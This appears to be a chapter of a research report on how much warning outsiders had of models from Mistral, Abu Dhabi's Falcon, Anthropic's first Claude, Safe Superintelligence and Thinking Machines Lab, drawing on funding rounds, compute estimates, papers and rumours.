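Mistral 7B was not a frontier model. Even if its chips had run at an H100's peak speed throughout, 200,000 GPU-hours would come to 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth of the estimate for GPT-4. Mistral 7B competed with other downloadable models, including Meta's Llama 2, which was the usual yardstick, and Abu Dhabi's Falcon models, which had also appeared that year. Mixtral then took the lead among downloadable models. It matched GPT-3.5, but The Decoder observed at the time that many organisations seemed able to do so, while GPT-4 remained unmatched.

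Among Mistral's early models, Mistral Large most plausibly approached the frontier. It came out 11 months after GPT-4, and Mistral kept it as a commercial product, in line with the memo. A government worried about highly capable models would have most needed to anticipate this release. It came eight and a half months after the seed round, which gave more than twice as much warning as for Mistral 7B. During that time, Mistral also released two models from which the public could judge the team's skill directly.

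The early releases probably do not show that a small team can reach the frontier cheaply. Mensch told Gil that Mistral first worked on efficiency, then raised more money and bought more computing power because it needed both to make stronger models. He had already told Smith in September 2023 that selling shares to pay for compute made poor economic sense and that Mistral might have to own or share hardware.

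### Mistral in late 2026

Mistral previewed its current flagship, the 1 trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 27 October as the planned release date for the weights. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks and released the weights by 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

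Mistral calls Mistral Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but the margins are thin. *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports a score of 19.7% on a private test of code quality, compared with 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 41% on a test of work in a computer terminal, compared with 40% for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Mistral also claims to lead open models in defensive security, but its own chart of one security index shows two Chinese models ahead. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral's 78% of the time. Mistral is thus among the leading developers of open models but some way behind the best developers of closed ones, roughly where it stood after releasing Mixtral.

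Mistral's hardware has become much easier to see. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips (Le Recul, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026), more than seven times as many as it used for Mistral 7B. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips (Dominguez, *Mistral raised €105M at seed with 6 employees*, 2026). It still rents newer Nvidia clusters from CoreWeave, so the Paris site is only part of the hardware it can train on.

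## What did the Falcon models show about a state-funded entrant?

The government of Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), paid for the Falcon models through its Advanced Technology Research Council, which it had set up to make the city "a world-leading research center", according to Thomas's *Man on a Mission*. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the council's applied research arm. Because TII was publicly funded, it needed no funding round for journalists to report and had no investors to leak a memo like Mistral's, so outsiders depended mostly on what TII and its suppliers chose to publish.

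### What Abu Dhabi had announced before 2023

The UAE appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017, according to a Time article carried by Readly (2024). The government set out in its national AI strategy to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, lists goals from the strategy such as a "fertile ecosystem" for AI, digital infrastructure for testing it, and closer ties between research and industry. The government could have met all of these by buying models from American companies, so the strategy was weak evidence that it would train its own.

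What the government built was more informative. It founded TII in 2020 and added an AI research centre in 2021, and by March 2023 the institute had more than 600 staff, according to Middle East AI News' *Can UAE-built Falcon rival global AI models?*

The clearest sign came in April 2022 with Noor, an Arabic language model with 10 billion parameters. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Announces Launch of NOOR* (2022) reported that the institute had trained Noor on 128 Nvidia A100 chips and had built its own system for crawling and filtering web text. TII had worked with LightOn, a Paris company that specialises in very large models. Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed the unit responsible, called Noor only a first step. The announcement showed that TII had a team, a data pipeline and one finished training run. But Noor had about a seventeenth as many parameters as GPT-3, which was then two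 years old, and the language-industry magazine MultiLingual covered it as Arabic-language news in *NOOR, the new largest NLP model for the Arabic language*.

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team started writing Falcon's software in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and started training in December. Outsiders seem to have learned of neither until 2023.

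### Falcon-40B

TII announced a 40-billion-parameter model on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon LLM* (2023) called the model proprietary and claimed that it beat GPT-3 with 75% of GPT-3's training compute. Ray Johnson, the institute's chief executive, said that TII would have news of "a huge increase in capabilities" by the end of the year. Outsiders could not test the claims about Falcon-40B until TII released the weights ten weeks after the announcement.

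| Model | Public from | A100s | Training compute | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor, 10 billion parameters | April 2022 | 128 | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
| Falcon-40B | March 2023, weights in May | 384 | 2.4 × 10²³ operations | Royalties, then none |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | Up to 4,096 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations | Free, with limits on hosting |

TII rented the chips for both Falcon models from Amazon's cloud division. Microsoft's *tiiuae-falcon-40b* reports that the 40-billion-parameter model took two months to train. That run used about an eightieth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and the rented cluster, like Mistral's, was too small for outsiders to spot.

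Falcon's terms of use changed quickly. ITWeb (2023) carried TII's press release of 25 May, which described the licence as based on the principles of Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. But the licence itself, published by TII (2023), required commercial users to pay royalties. The Decoder's *FalconLM open-source language model beats Meta's LLaMA* (2023) reported that these applied above $1 million in revenue. The licence also counted any model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative work, so a company selling such a model could have owed royalties too. On 31 May, TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) announced that the institute had dropped the royalties and adopted Apache 2.0 itself.

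By then Falcon-40B ranked first on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, ahead of Meta's LLaMA. The leaderboard included only models that people could download, so GPT-4 was not on it.

### RefinedWeb

TII and LightOn also published their data work, in more detail than any other entrant discussed so far. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) described it in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* in June 2023, after the weights were released, and noted that Falcon-40B had already been trained on the dataset. The data processing had finished only in early January, a month after training began. According to Almazrouei and colleagues, the team started training without knowing how much text it would have.

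Developers commonly believed at the time that a strong model needed curated text, such as books and technical papers, as well as web pages. But curated text is scarce, and under DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling rule, a model the size of GPT-3 needs at least 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the largest public English datasets then contained. So the Falcon team tried to clean web pages well enough to replace most of the curated text.

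It started from CommonCrawl, a public archive of the web, and worked through the pages in three stages:

1. The team rejected pages by their address, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words. It then extracted the main text from the raw pages, because CommonCrawl's ready-made text still had menus and advertisements in it. A classifier identified the language of each page. After the non-English pages were gone, 48% of the documents remained.
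2. Simple rules removed pages that repeated themselves, had an odd length or contained too many symbols, all typical of machine-written spam. The team also deleted stray lines such as counts of "likes", and dropped a page entirely if this cut more than 5% of it. That left 23%.
3. The last stage removed duplicates. The team computed a set of fingerprints for each page from its runs of five tokens and discarded pages whose fingerprints closely matched another's. It then cut every passage of more than 50 tokens that appeared word for word elsewhere. About 12% of the archive survived.

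The result was 5 trillion tokens of English text, of which the team released 600 billion.

To test the method, Penedo and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their data. With 1 billion parameters and 27 billion tokens, a model trained on the unfiltered web text averaged 52.7% on six tasks. Filtering the text raised the average to 54.3%, and removing duplicates raised it to 56.2%. Training on The Pile, a popular curated dataset, gave 53.4%, while training on C4, an older public web dataset, gave 55.7%. RefinedWeb's main advantage over C4 was that it was about 14 times larger.

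Five of the paper's nine authors listed the French start-up LightOn as their affiliation, and four listed TII. The partnership was already public from the Noor announcement, but the author list suggested that much of TII's expertise came from LightOn.

### The clues to Falcon-180B

The RefinedWeb paper came too late to warn anyone about Falcon-40B, but it was an excellent clue to the next model. Penedo and colleagues had designed their pipeline for models of 40 to 200 billion parameters. The same month, in Almazrouei, in *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*, a post on Amazon's website, readers could learn that TII was already training the next Falcon on 3,136 A100s. The post also gave a speed of 166 trillion operations per second per chip, from a test in late 2022 on a model with 147 billion parameters. In 90 days, that makes

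3,136 chips × 1.66 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

By the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek's V2, a GPT-3-sized model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens would need

6 × 175 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Three months later, TII released Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An outsider could have predicted its size almost exactly from two public English-language documents, though nobody seems to have published such a forecast. The cloud provider had published some of what it knew about its customer as marketing.

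### How good was Falcon-180B?

The run took about 7 million GPU-hours, according to The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023). That is about 150 trillion operations per second per chip, close to the speed in the Amazon post. Perrigo and Dickstein (2024) reported in *Desert Power* that a team of 25 built a model for 4,000 chips and that training it cost several million dollars. If that was Falcon-180B, TII paid roughly a dollar per GPU-hour, a low but possible price for an older chip rented in bulk.

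On release day, 6 September 2023, TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023) ranked Falcon-180B just behind GPT-4 and level with PaLM 2 Large, the Google model that powered the chatbot Bard. The comparison with PaLM 2 rests on a set of language tests on which Falcon averaged 77.1% and PaLM 2 Large 77.5%. Falcon-180B compared less well on other tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it scored 70.6%, barely ahead of GPT-3.5 and about 16 points behind GPT-4. On the HumanEval programming problems it scored 35.4%, the same as Inflection-1 and about 13 points behind GPT-3.5.

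Falcon-180B ranked first among downloadable base models on Hugging Face, with 68.74 points to 67.35 for Meta's Llama 2, according to Maginative's *Falcon 180B*. TII had used four times Llama 2's compute to gain that 1.4-point lead. Almazrouei and colleagues found that the wording of a test could change a score by far more. Falcon-180B's score on one set of science questions rose from 47.6% to 76.4% when they listed the possible answers in the prompt.

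TII released Falcon-180B under its own new licence. According to TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies could build and sell products on the model but needed separate permission to offer it to others as a shared online service. Alek Tarkowski argued in Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) that this restriction broke the open-source standard. He also noted that Amazon, on whose cloud TII had trained the model, was offering it, apparently without being bound by the restriction, though the terms of their partnership were not public.

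### Did anyone expect a Gulf entrant?

The day after TII announced Falcon in March 2023, Middle East AI News wrote that the model was "not an entirely unexpected discovery" for those who followed Abu Dhabi's research, citing TII's growth and Noor. It also predicted more news of Falcon. The site had not named a date or a level of ability beforehand, so this shows that someone in the region had noticed TII, and perhaps little more. Al-Monitor's *UAE center unveils Falcon LLM, 'better, faster' ChatGPT rival* (2023) also covered the announcement.

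Western readers learned about Falcon later. Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers* (2023) reported that TII "surprised many" with the May release, ten weeks after the public announcement. *Falcon Ascends*, an American AI newsletter, still explained to its readers what the UAE was. GPT-4's launch had dominated the news in March, and most discussion of national competition in AI was about the United States and China. TII had published everything in English, so language was not an obstacle.

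The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told Axios that Falcon was one result of two decades of planning, but he had an obvious reason to present it that way, and TII was three years old. Officials tied Falcon to the national strategy in nearly every announcement, but only once they had a model to show. An analyst would have had far fewer candidates to watch by looking for public institutes that had already trained a model with billions of parameters, as TII had by April 2022, than by following every country with an AI strategy.

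### Why Falcon fell behind

Almazrouei and colleagues openly described the Falcon models' weaknesses. They had done most of their research before December 2022, and the field had since moved on. Code made up only 3% of the training data, although they could have collected enough for 10–30%. The models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, a small limit for long conversations or programming. They also believed that GPT-4 had used four to five times as much training compute, and that this explained most of the performance gap.

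Falcon-180B was also expensive to run. The model's documentation, TII's *falcon-180B*, recommends at least 400 gigabytes of memory. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) gives a minimum of 320 gigabytes but still concludes that the model's size defeats a main purpose of open models, which is to let people run them on ordinary hardware. Three months after Falcon-180B, Mistral matched GPT-3.5 with Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 12.9 billion parameters for each token, compared with Falcon-180B's 180 billion. Almazrouei and colleagues had also named mixtures of experts as a promising way to cut running costs, but they published that only in November.

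TII then turned to small models. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) dates the licence for Falcon 2, which has 11 billion parameters, to May 2024. In August, TII followed it with Falcon Mamba, which has 7 billion. Falcon Mamba is a state-space model, a type the original team had avoided because nobody had proved it at scale. In an interview for The Circuit's *UAE’s Falcon Mamba breaks new ground in artificial intelligence* (2024), TII researcher Dr. Hacid said it could handle very large files without running out of memory. TII dates the Falcon 3 licence to December 2024.

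The institute's leaders still wanted to compete with the leading developers. In September 2024, Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the research council, told Time that he was working on a larger model that would rival OpenAI's GPT-4o and handle more than text. None of the three 2024 releases was that model. He also said that countries needed an open alternative to the large companies' AI. By then, Serbia, Uzbekistan and the state of São Paulo had agreed to use Falcon models.

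Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, has defended its small models, telling Computer Weekly that efficiency is "critical for real-world deployment" and that compact models give more people access to advanced AI. In May 2025, when TII announced a partnership with Amazon and the Emirati company AI71 to sell AI to governments, she described the market as dominated by "a few legacy players". A government that wants influence abroad and systems it can run on its own machines may be satisfied with small models. Unlike the backers of private entrants that fell back, the government behind TII did not have to recover its money quickly, and TII has kept releasing models without being near the frontier.

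Falcon has also lost its place among open models, where Mistral's closest rivals in October 2026 were Chinese.

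## Was Anthropic hidden between its founding in 2021 and the release of Claude?

Anthropic named its founders, its investors and its plan to build large AI systems almost two years before it released Claude in March 2023. Like TII, it also published papers with enough detail for outsiders to work out how much computing power its models had required. But it trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for its own research, and disclosed this only six days before the release.

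| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2021 | Announcement of the company and a $124 million funding round | Yes |
| December 2021 | Paper on language models of up to 52 billion parameters | Yes |
| April 2022 | Paper on a chat assistant trained with human feedback | Yes |
| 29 April 2022 | Announcement of a $580 million round | Yes |
| Spring 2022 | Training of the first version of Claude | No |
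| December 2022 | Paper on Constitutional AI | Yes |
| Around the turn of 2023 | Partner companies start testing Claude | Partly |
| 8 March 2023 | Post dating Claude's training to spring 2022 | Yes |
| 14 March 2023 | Release of Claude | Yes |

### The break with OpenAI and the first $704 million

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI as a group. Dario Amodei had been its vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. The Financial Times covered the split on the day of the announcement in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021). An abstract of the article attributes the split to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1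 billion. Vox and TechCrunch also covered the new company, according to the references on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

Sources differ on when Anthropic began. The EA Forum gives May 2021, the month the company announced itself. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) gives 2020, and Anthropic gives the beginning of 2021. If Anthropic's date is right, the company operated for about five months before its announcement.

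In the announcement, Anthropic (2021) listed the team's earlier research, which included GPT-3 and scaling laws. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve as developers increase its size, training data and compute. Because the team had derived those formulas and then trained GPT-3, outsiders had much better evidence that it could build a large language model than they had for High-Flyer's young recruits. The company planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems", and it was hiring. Dario Amodei added that the goal was to build more capable systems and then deploy them, though he expected to concentrate on research at first. So the plan to release something was public from the first day, but without a date.

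Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second funding round eleven months later. Anthropic had about 40 staff by then and planned to use the $580 million for large-scale experimental infrastructure. It did not say how many chips it had or planned to get.

### What a careful reader could infer from the papers

Most of what outsiders could learn about Anthropic's models came from two papers. For the first, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained seven models, each about four times the size of the one before. The largest had 52 billion parameters, and they trained all seven on 400 billion tokens. They put the compute for the largest at 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which the usual rule of thumb confirms:

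6 × 52 billion × 400 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

TII later said that Falcon-40B took 75% of GPT-3's training compute, which implies that GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ floating-point operations. So within a year of its founding, Anthropic had trained a model with a bit more than a third of GPT-3's compute and 30% of its parameters. Anthropic's models could take in 8,192 tokens at once, four times as many as the Falcon models of 2023. Python code made up 10% of their training data, compared with 3% for all code in Falcon's.

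An outsider could also have estimated how little of its money Anthropic had used. If it trained on A100s running at a third of the speed that DeepSeek later measured, the largest model would have taken about 455,000 GPU-hours, or 19 days on 1,000 chips. At $4 an hour, twice the price DeepSeek assumed for its V3 run, that would have cost $1.8 million, or 1.5% of the first round. The next model up in the series would have had roughly 200 billion parameters and cost about $7 million to train on the same amount of text, so anyone who had read the paper and the funding announcement could have expected Anthropic to pass GPT-3's size soon. After April 2022, a tenth of the second round would have bought about 12 times GPT-3's compute on the same assumptions. The chip type, speed and price are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for money to have been the limit.

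Askell and colleagues also explained who did what. Tom Henighan managed the company's research cluster, Sam McCandlish led pre-training, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, led work on training models across many chips. All 22 authors appear again on the second paper four months later, along with nine others, for a total of 31 names at a company of about 40. Some of the nine may not have been new hires, since Askell and colleagues had already thanked at least one of them, Liane Lovitt, for her support.

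The research was about alignment, that is, getting a model to behave as people want. Askell and colleagues made a plain language model act like an assistant by putting 14 made-up conversations with a polite and accurate assistant in front of the user's question. The largest models did as well or nearly as well on programming tests with this text as without it. The team then had contractors chat with two models at a time and pick the more helpful and honest reply, for about 6,000 comparisons. Ratings rose steadily with size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored about the same. Askell and colleagues thought the two did differ in ability, but that contractors with brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly could not perceive the difference. If so, a journalist or official who had tried Anthropic's assistant for an afternoon might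 not have been able to judge how capable it was either.

The second paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), came closer to describing a product. Crowdworkers talked to the 52-billion-parameter models about anything they liked and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers trained a preference model to predict those choices, then trained the assistant to give replies that the preference model scored higher. For about the last five weeks, they repeated this roughly once a week, using new choices crowdworkers made while talking to the latest assistant. They collected around 160,000 comparisons. Other crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, and the researchers used those examples to teach the assistant to refuse.

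The results suggested that people would want to use the assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the final version's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warned that the comparison was not adversarial and might not reflect real-world tasks. The training also improved the larger models on nearly all the standard tests, and they argued that it made models easier to use and deploy. While discussing why small models had given misleading results, they called their own models "near the state-of-the-art", but noted that Google's LaMDA and OpenAI's InstructGPT used somewhat larger ones.

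Anthropic also published examples of the assistant's failures. Asked whether five is greater than seven, the assistant said yes. When a researcher pointed out that seven is five plus two, it gave a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number. Outsiders could not use the assistant, but they could read many of its replies because Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons as a dataset.

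A careful reader in the spring of 2022, about seven months before ChatGPT came out, could have concluded that Anthropic had a working general-purpose chatbot. That reader would probably have thought Anthropic was a little behind OpenAI and Google but had the staff and money to catch up. Researchers at Google had certainly noticed Anthropic's work, though that doesn't mean they expected the company to succeed. Bai and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM team had measured how well people do on the test questions from Anthropic's first paper. People averaged 75%, and Anthropic's preference model scored 86%.

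The papers were less informative about what came next. *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, described training a harmless assistant with feedback from an AI model in place of human judgements about harm. For the underlying models, it referred readers to the recipe in the April paper. Someone following Anthropic only through its papers would have seen no announcement of a new generation of models.

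That was partly a matter of policy. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company generally doesn't publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It does publish most of its alignment work. The papers therefore showed only the minimum Anthropic could do, and its best model was the one least likely to appear in them. A reader could have guessed this earlier, but couldn't have known how far the company's abilities exceeded that minimum.

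### The version of Claude that Anthropic held back

The main evidence that Claude existed in 2022 is the same post of 8 March 2023. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Dario Amodei said on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026 that the company had feared setting off an arms race that would leave too little time for safety work, and that holding Claude back was "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) and NDTV.

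Both accounts come from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for restraint. The April 2022 paper is better evidence because the company published it before it had any restraint to describe. The paper shows that Anthropic had a chat assistant by the date it later gave for Claude's training, built with the kind of human feedback that Anthropic lists among its safety techniques.

It is unclear whether that assistant was the first Claude. The dates fit, but a company worried about how far Claude was ahead of the public state of the art would probably not have published a detailed description of it. Bai and colleagues had also described their models as smaller than the competition's, so Claude may have been a larger model trained at about the same time. Outsiders could read about Claude 11 months before its release, without knowing its name, if it was the assistant in the paper. If it was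 a stronger model, they had no public evidence of it.

Some readers of the 2023 post were sceptical about Anthropic's motive for releasing Claude. On the EA Forum's copy, *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one commenter recalled that Claude's first limited deployment came about two months after FTX went bankrupt and a month before Google invested. Another asked why a for-profit company like Google would put in $300 million. On this reading, Anthropic released Claude because its largest backer had collapsed and it needed new money. The first commenter was working from memory, but the timing is suggestive.

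But it explains the release better than the delay. In the spring of 2022, Anthropic had just raised $580 million and was under little pressure to earn revenue. Waiting would also have looked cheap, because nobody yet knew how many people would want a chatbot. Amodei's description of the decision as expensive depends on what happened after ChatGPT came out. If Anthropic could have released a usable product, as the April paper suggests, it did show restraint, but this took less willpower in 2022 than it appears to have taken in hindsight. Anthropic may also have thought its assistant wasn't ready, since it could get confused over whether five is greater than seven.

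Another objection is that holding Claude back did little to slow anyone down. In LessWrong comments on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one person claimed that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude's abilities. The same person estimated a chance of about 30% that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another commenter replied that OpenAI may well have felt pressure from Anthropic, but that Anthropic still deserved credit for not starting the public rush. The claim of a leak is hearsay. If it is true, a competitor learned about Claude months before any government had a public document about it, much as OpenAI and Microsoft may have known about DeepSeek's queries before anyone else.

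None of these disagreements about motive affects the dates.

### How much of the lead time was real warning?

Anthropic released Claude 655 days after it announced itself, or about 21 and a half months. Spring 2022 was between 9 and 12 months before the release. Subtracting one from the other gives the time between the first public signal and the model's existence:

21.5 months − 9 to 12 months ≈ 10 to 12 months.

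So about half of the apparent lead time came after Anthropic had the model. A government that wanted to talk to the company before it trained Claude would have had roughly a year, not the nearly two years the release date suggests. The public had much less notice of Claude itself. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude* (2023) that it had spent the previous few months testing the model privately with partners, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. Their staff knew about Claude before the public could ask for access on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

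Amodei called the 2022 model an early version, and Anthropic had most of a year to improve it, so the Claude that customers got was probably better. The right starting date depends on the concern. People outside the company can misuse a model only once they have access to it. But a thief could steal its weights, or the developer could use it to speed up its own research, as soon as it exists, so the 2022 date is the relevant one for those risks.

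The delay between finishing a model and releasing it also varies from company to company. Mistral had no apparent reason to hold back its first model, and TII announced Falcon-40B within weeks of finishing its two-month training run. Ranking developers by their time to release would therefore make Anthropic look slower at building models than it was. Outsiders can rarely correct for this, because they know the length of the delay only if the developer reveals it, as Anthropic did. If a lab publishes almost nothing, as is the case with SSI, they may not even learn that a finished model exists.

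Developers have continued to tell some people about their models before others. OpenAI chose to brief American officials before it released its first reasoning model in 2024, which gave them a warning the public didn't have.

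## What can be known about Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab?

Anthropic published papers while it was holding Claude back, so outsiders could estimate the size of its models. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has published no research and released no model since Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders started it in June 2024. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati launched eight months later, also had famous founders, billions of dollars and plenty of chips but no model at first. Since July 2026, however, anyone has been able to download and test its models.

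| Date | SSI | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Founding | |
| September 2024 | $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation | |
| February 2025 | | Founding |
| April 2025 | $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation | Reported talks on a $2 billion round |
| June–July 2025 | Daniel Gross leaves for Meta | $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation |
| May 2026 | | Preview of an "interaction model" |
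| July 2026 | Nvidia invests | Inkling, with open weights |
| August 2026 | A rumoured first model fails to appear | |
| November 2026 | Still no release | Inkling 2 Small and Inkling 2 Mini |

### SSI's first two years

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded SSI with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and the researcher Daniel Levy. They promised to release nothing before their single product, a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). They called this scaling "in peace", according to 机器之心. Because they announced this plan, outsiders can infer little from their silence about whether the research has stalled or succeeded.

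Greenoaks, an investment firm, led SSI's April 2025 round with $500 million, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation*. SSI's valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months, but it is unclear what investors had learned in that time. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* cited a Financial Times report that even investors had seen little of the research, and suggested that they were paying for the founders' reputations.

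In April, CTech cited sources who said that SSI was developing its models on tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs, and that it was Google Cloud's largest outside customer for them. SSI had only about 20 employees at the time. Google must have known how much computing power SSI was using, but neither company published a figure.

The money sets only a loose upper limit. Suppose SSI spent a third of its first $3 billion on renting chips like Nvidia's H100 at $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its V3 run. That buys 500 million GPU-hours. At a third of peak speed,

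500 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 6.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations,

or about four times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 3. TPU prices and speeds differ, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. SSI could have afforded one of the largest training runs in the world in 2025. It could also have spent the year on small experiments.

In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI and failed. Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left to join Meta's new superintelligence lab, and Sutskever took over his job. Gross's departure after a year is only weak evidence of trouble at SSI, because Meta was recruiting aggressively and nothing public indicates whether he had doubts about the research. SSI kept growing, and Globes put its staff at over 50 in August 2026.

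In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described 2012–2020 as an age of research and 2020–2025 as an age of scaling, in which developers improved models mainly by making them bigger. He thought the field was returning to research because current models generalise far worse than people do. The interview showed what kind of problem SSI was working on, but not whether it had solved any part of it.

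### What the July 2026 announcement confirmed

On 27 July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced a long-term partnership in a joint press release. They confirmed that Nvidia had made a "substantial" investment in SSI and that SSI would get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware. They said that together these would increase SSI's compute "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold. They also planned to collaborate on Nvidia's future platforms. They did not give the size of the investment, SSI's new valuation, the number of chips, a delivery date or any plan for a model. Since SSI had never disclosed how much compute it had, outsiders could not work out the new total.

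Globes wrote that Nvidia had invested about $5 billion in SSI, and the forecasting company FutureSearch uses the same figure in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Bloomberg reported "multiple billions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Adding $5 billion to the earlier rounds gives a total of $8 billion. But SiliconANGLE cites the data company PitchBook for a total of "more than $7 billion", which would also fit an investment of a little over $4 billion. FutureSearch warns that company-profile websites give totals from $3 billion to an invented $14.1 billion, and that one credits SSI with revenue it cannot have had. Nvidia probably invested between $4 billion and $5 billion, but neither company has confirmed that.

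The press release also mentions that Nvidia invested after "rare access" to SSI's research. This is the best public evidence that the research is good, because Nvidia's engineers could judge it far better than a venture capitalist could. But Nvidia had other reasons to invest, and might have done so even if the lab were only moderately promising. Globes expected SSI to spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia was also winning a customer from Google, because SSI had relied mainly on Google's TPUs until then, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

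Sutskever's statement was more useful than the investment. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said in the release, adding that a big Nvidia computer would allow SSI to do so. Taken literally, this means that SSI had not yet scaled up that research in late July.

### The August 2026 rumour

In early August, Gavin Baker said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Baker founded the investment firm Atreides Management, which is one of SSI's investors, so he might well have known.

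On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the developer, but his firm also had a stake in SSI. Later that day the commentator Andrew Curran posted that a lab outside the top tier had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Curran said he knew little and had only unverified hearsay, but added that people who had followed AI for long enough could tell which rumours sounded true.

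The next morning, 机器之心 concluded that these clues pointed to Sutskever's model. By that evening, Globes had reported that Baker expected the model by early the following week, and that some experts believed people close to Sutskever were already testing it. It quoted a researcher at the University of Toronto, where Sutskever did his doctorate, who had tried a model from an unnamed company and said it knew everything he had written in 15 years. According to Globes, SSI's model appeared to update its weights as it read, whereas an ordinary model's weights stay fixed after training and it holds a new document only in temporary memory. Globes also discussed how this could affect demand for processors.

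August ended without a model from SSI, and none had appeared by early December.

Of the four people behind the story, only Baker named SSI. Readers were already expecting a model from SSI, so they assumed that Casado, Curran and the Toronto researcher meant it too, and each new post seemed to confirm the previous one. The technical description seems to have come from combining Curran's hearsay with the Toronto post. If those two were about different companies, the model it described didn't exist.

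Baker may have been right about SSI's plans, which could have slipped, or Casado may have meant another company's model, since his firm invests in many AI companies. Outsiders cannot tell which. But they could have checked the rumour against the press release. A lab that said in late July that it needed a much bigger computer to scale up its research was unlikely to release the year's most important model within five weeks. It could have released a smaller first model, but nobody was predicting that.

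### FutureSearch's forecast

After Baker's remark, FutureSearch estimated a 38% chance that SSI would release or announce anything of its own in 2026, whether a model, a product or a paper. In the autumn it cut this to 8%, mainly because SSI had been silent for 28 months. It also noted that Baker's claim was second-hand, that SSI itself had said nothing, and that only something SSI published would count, not press reports.

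A simple rule gives almost the same number. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has not happened yet. After *n* months without a release,

chance of no release in the next *k* months = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1 + *k*).

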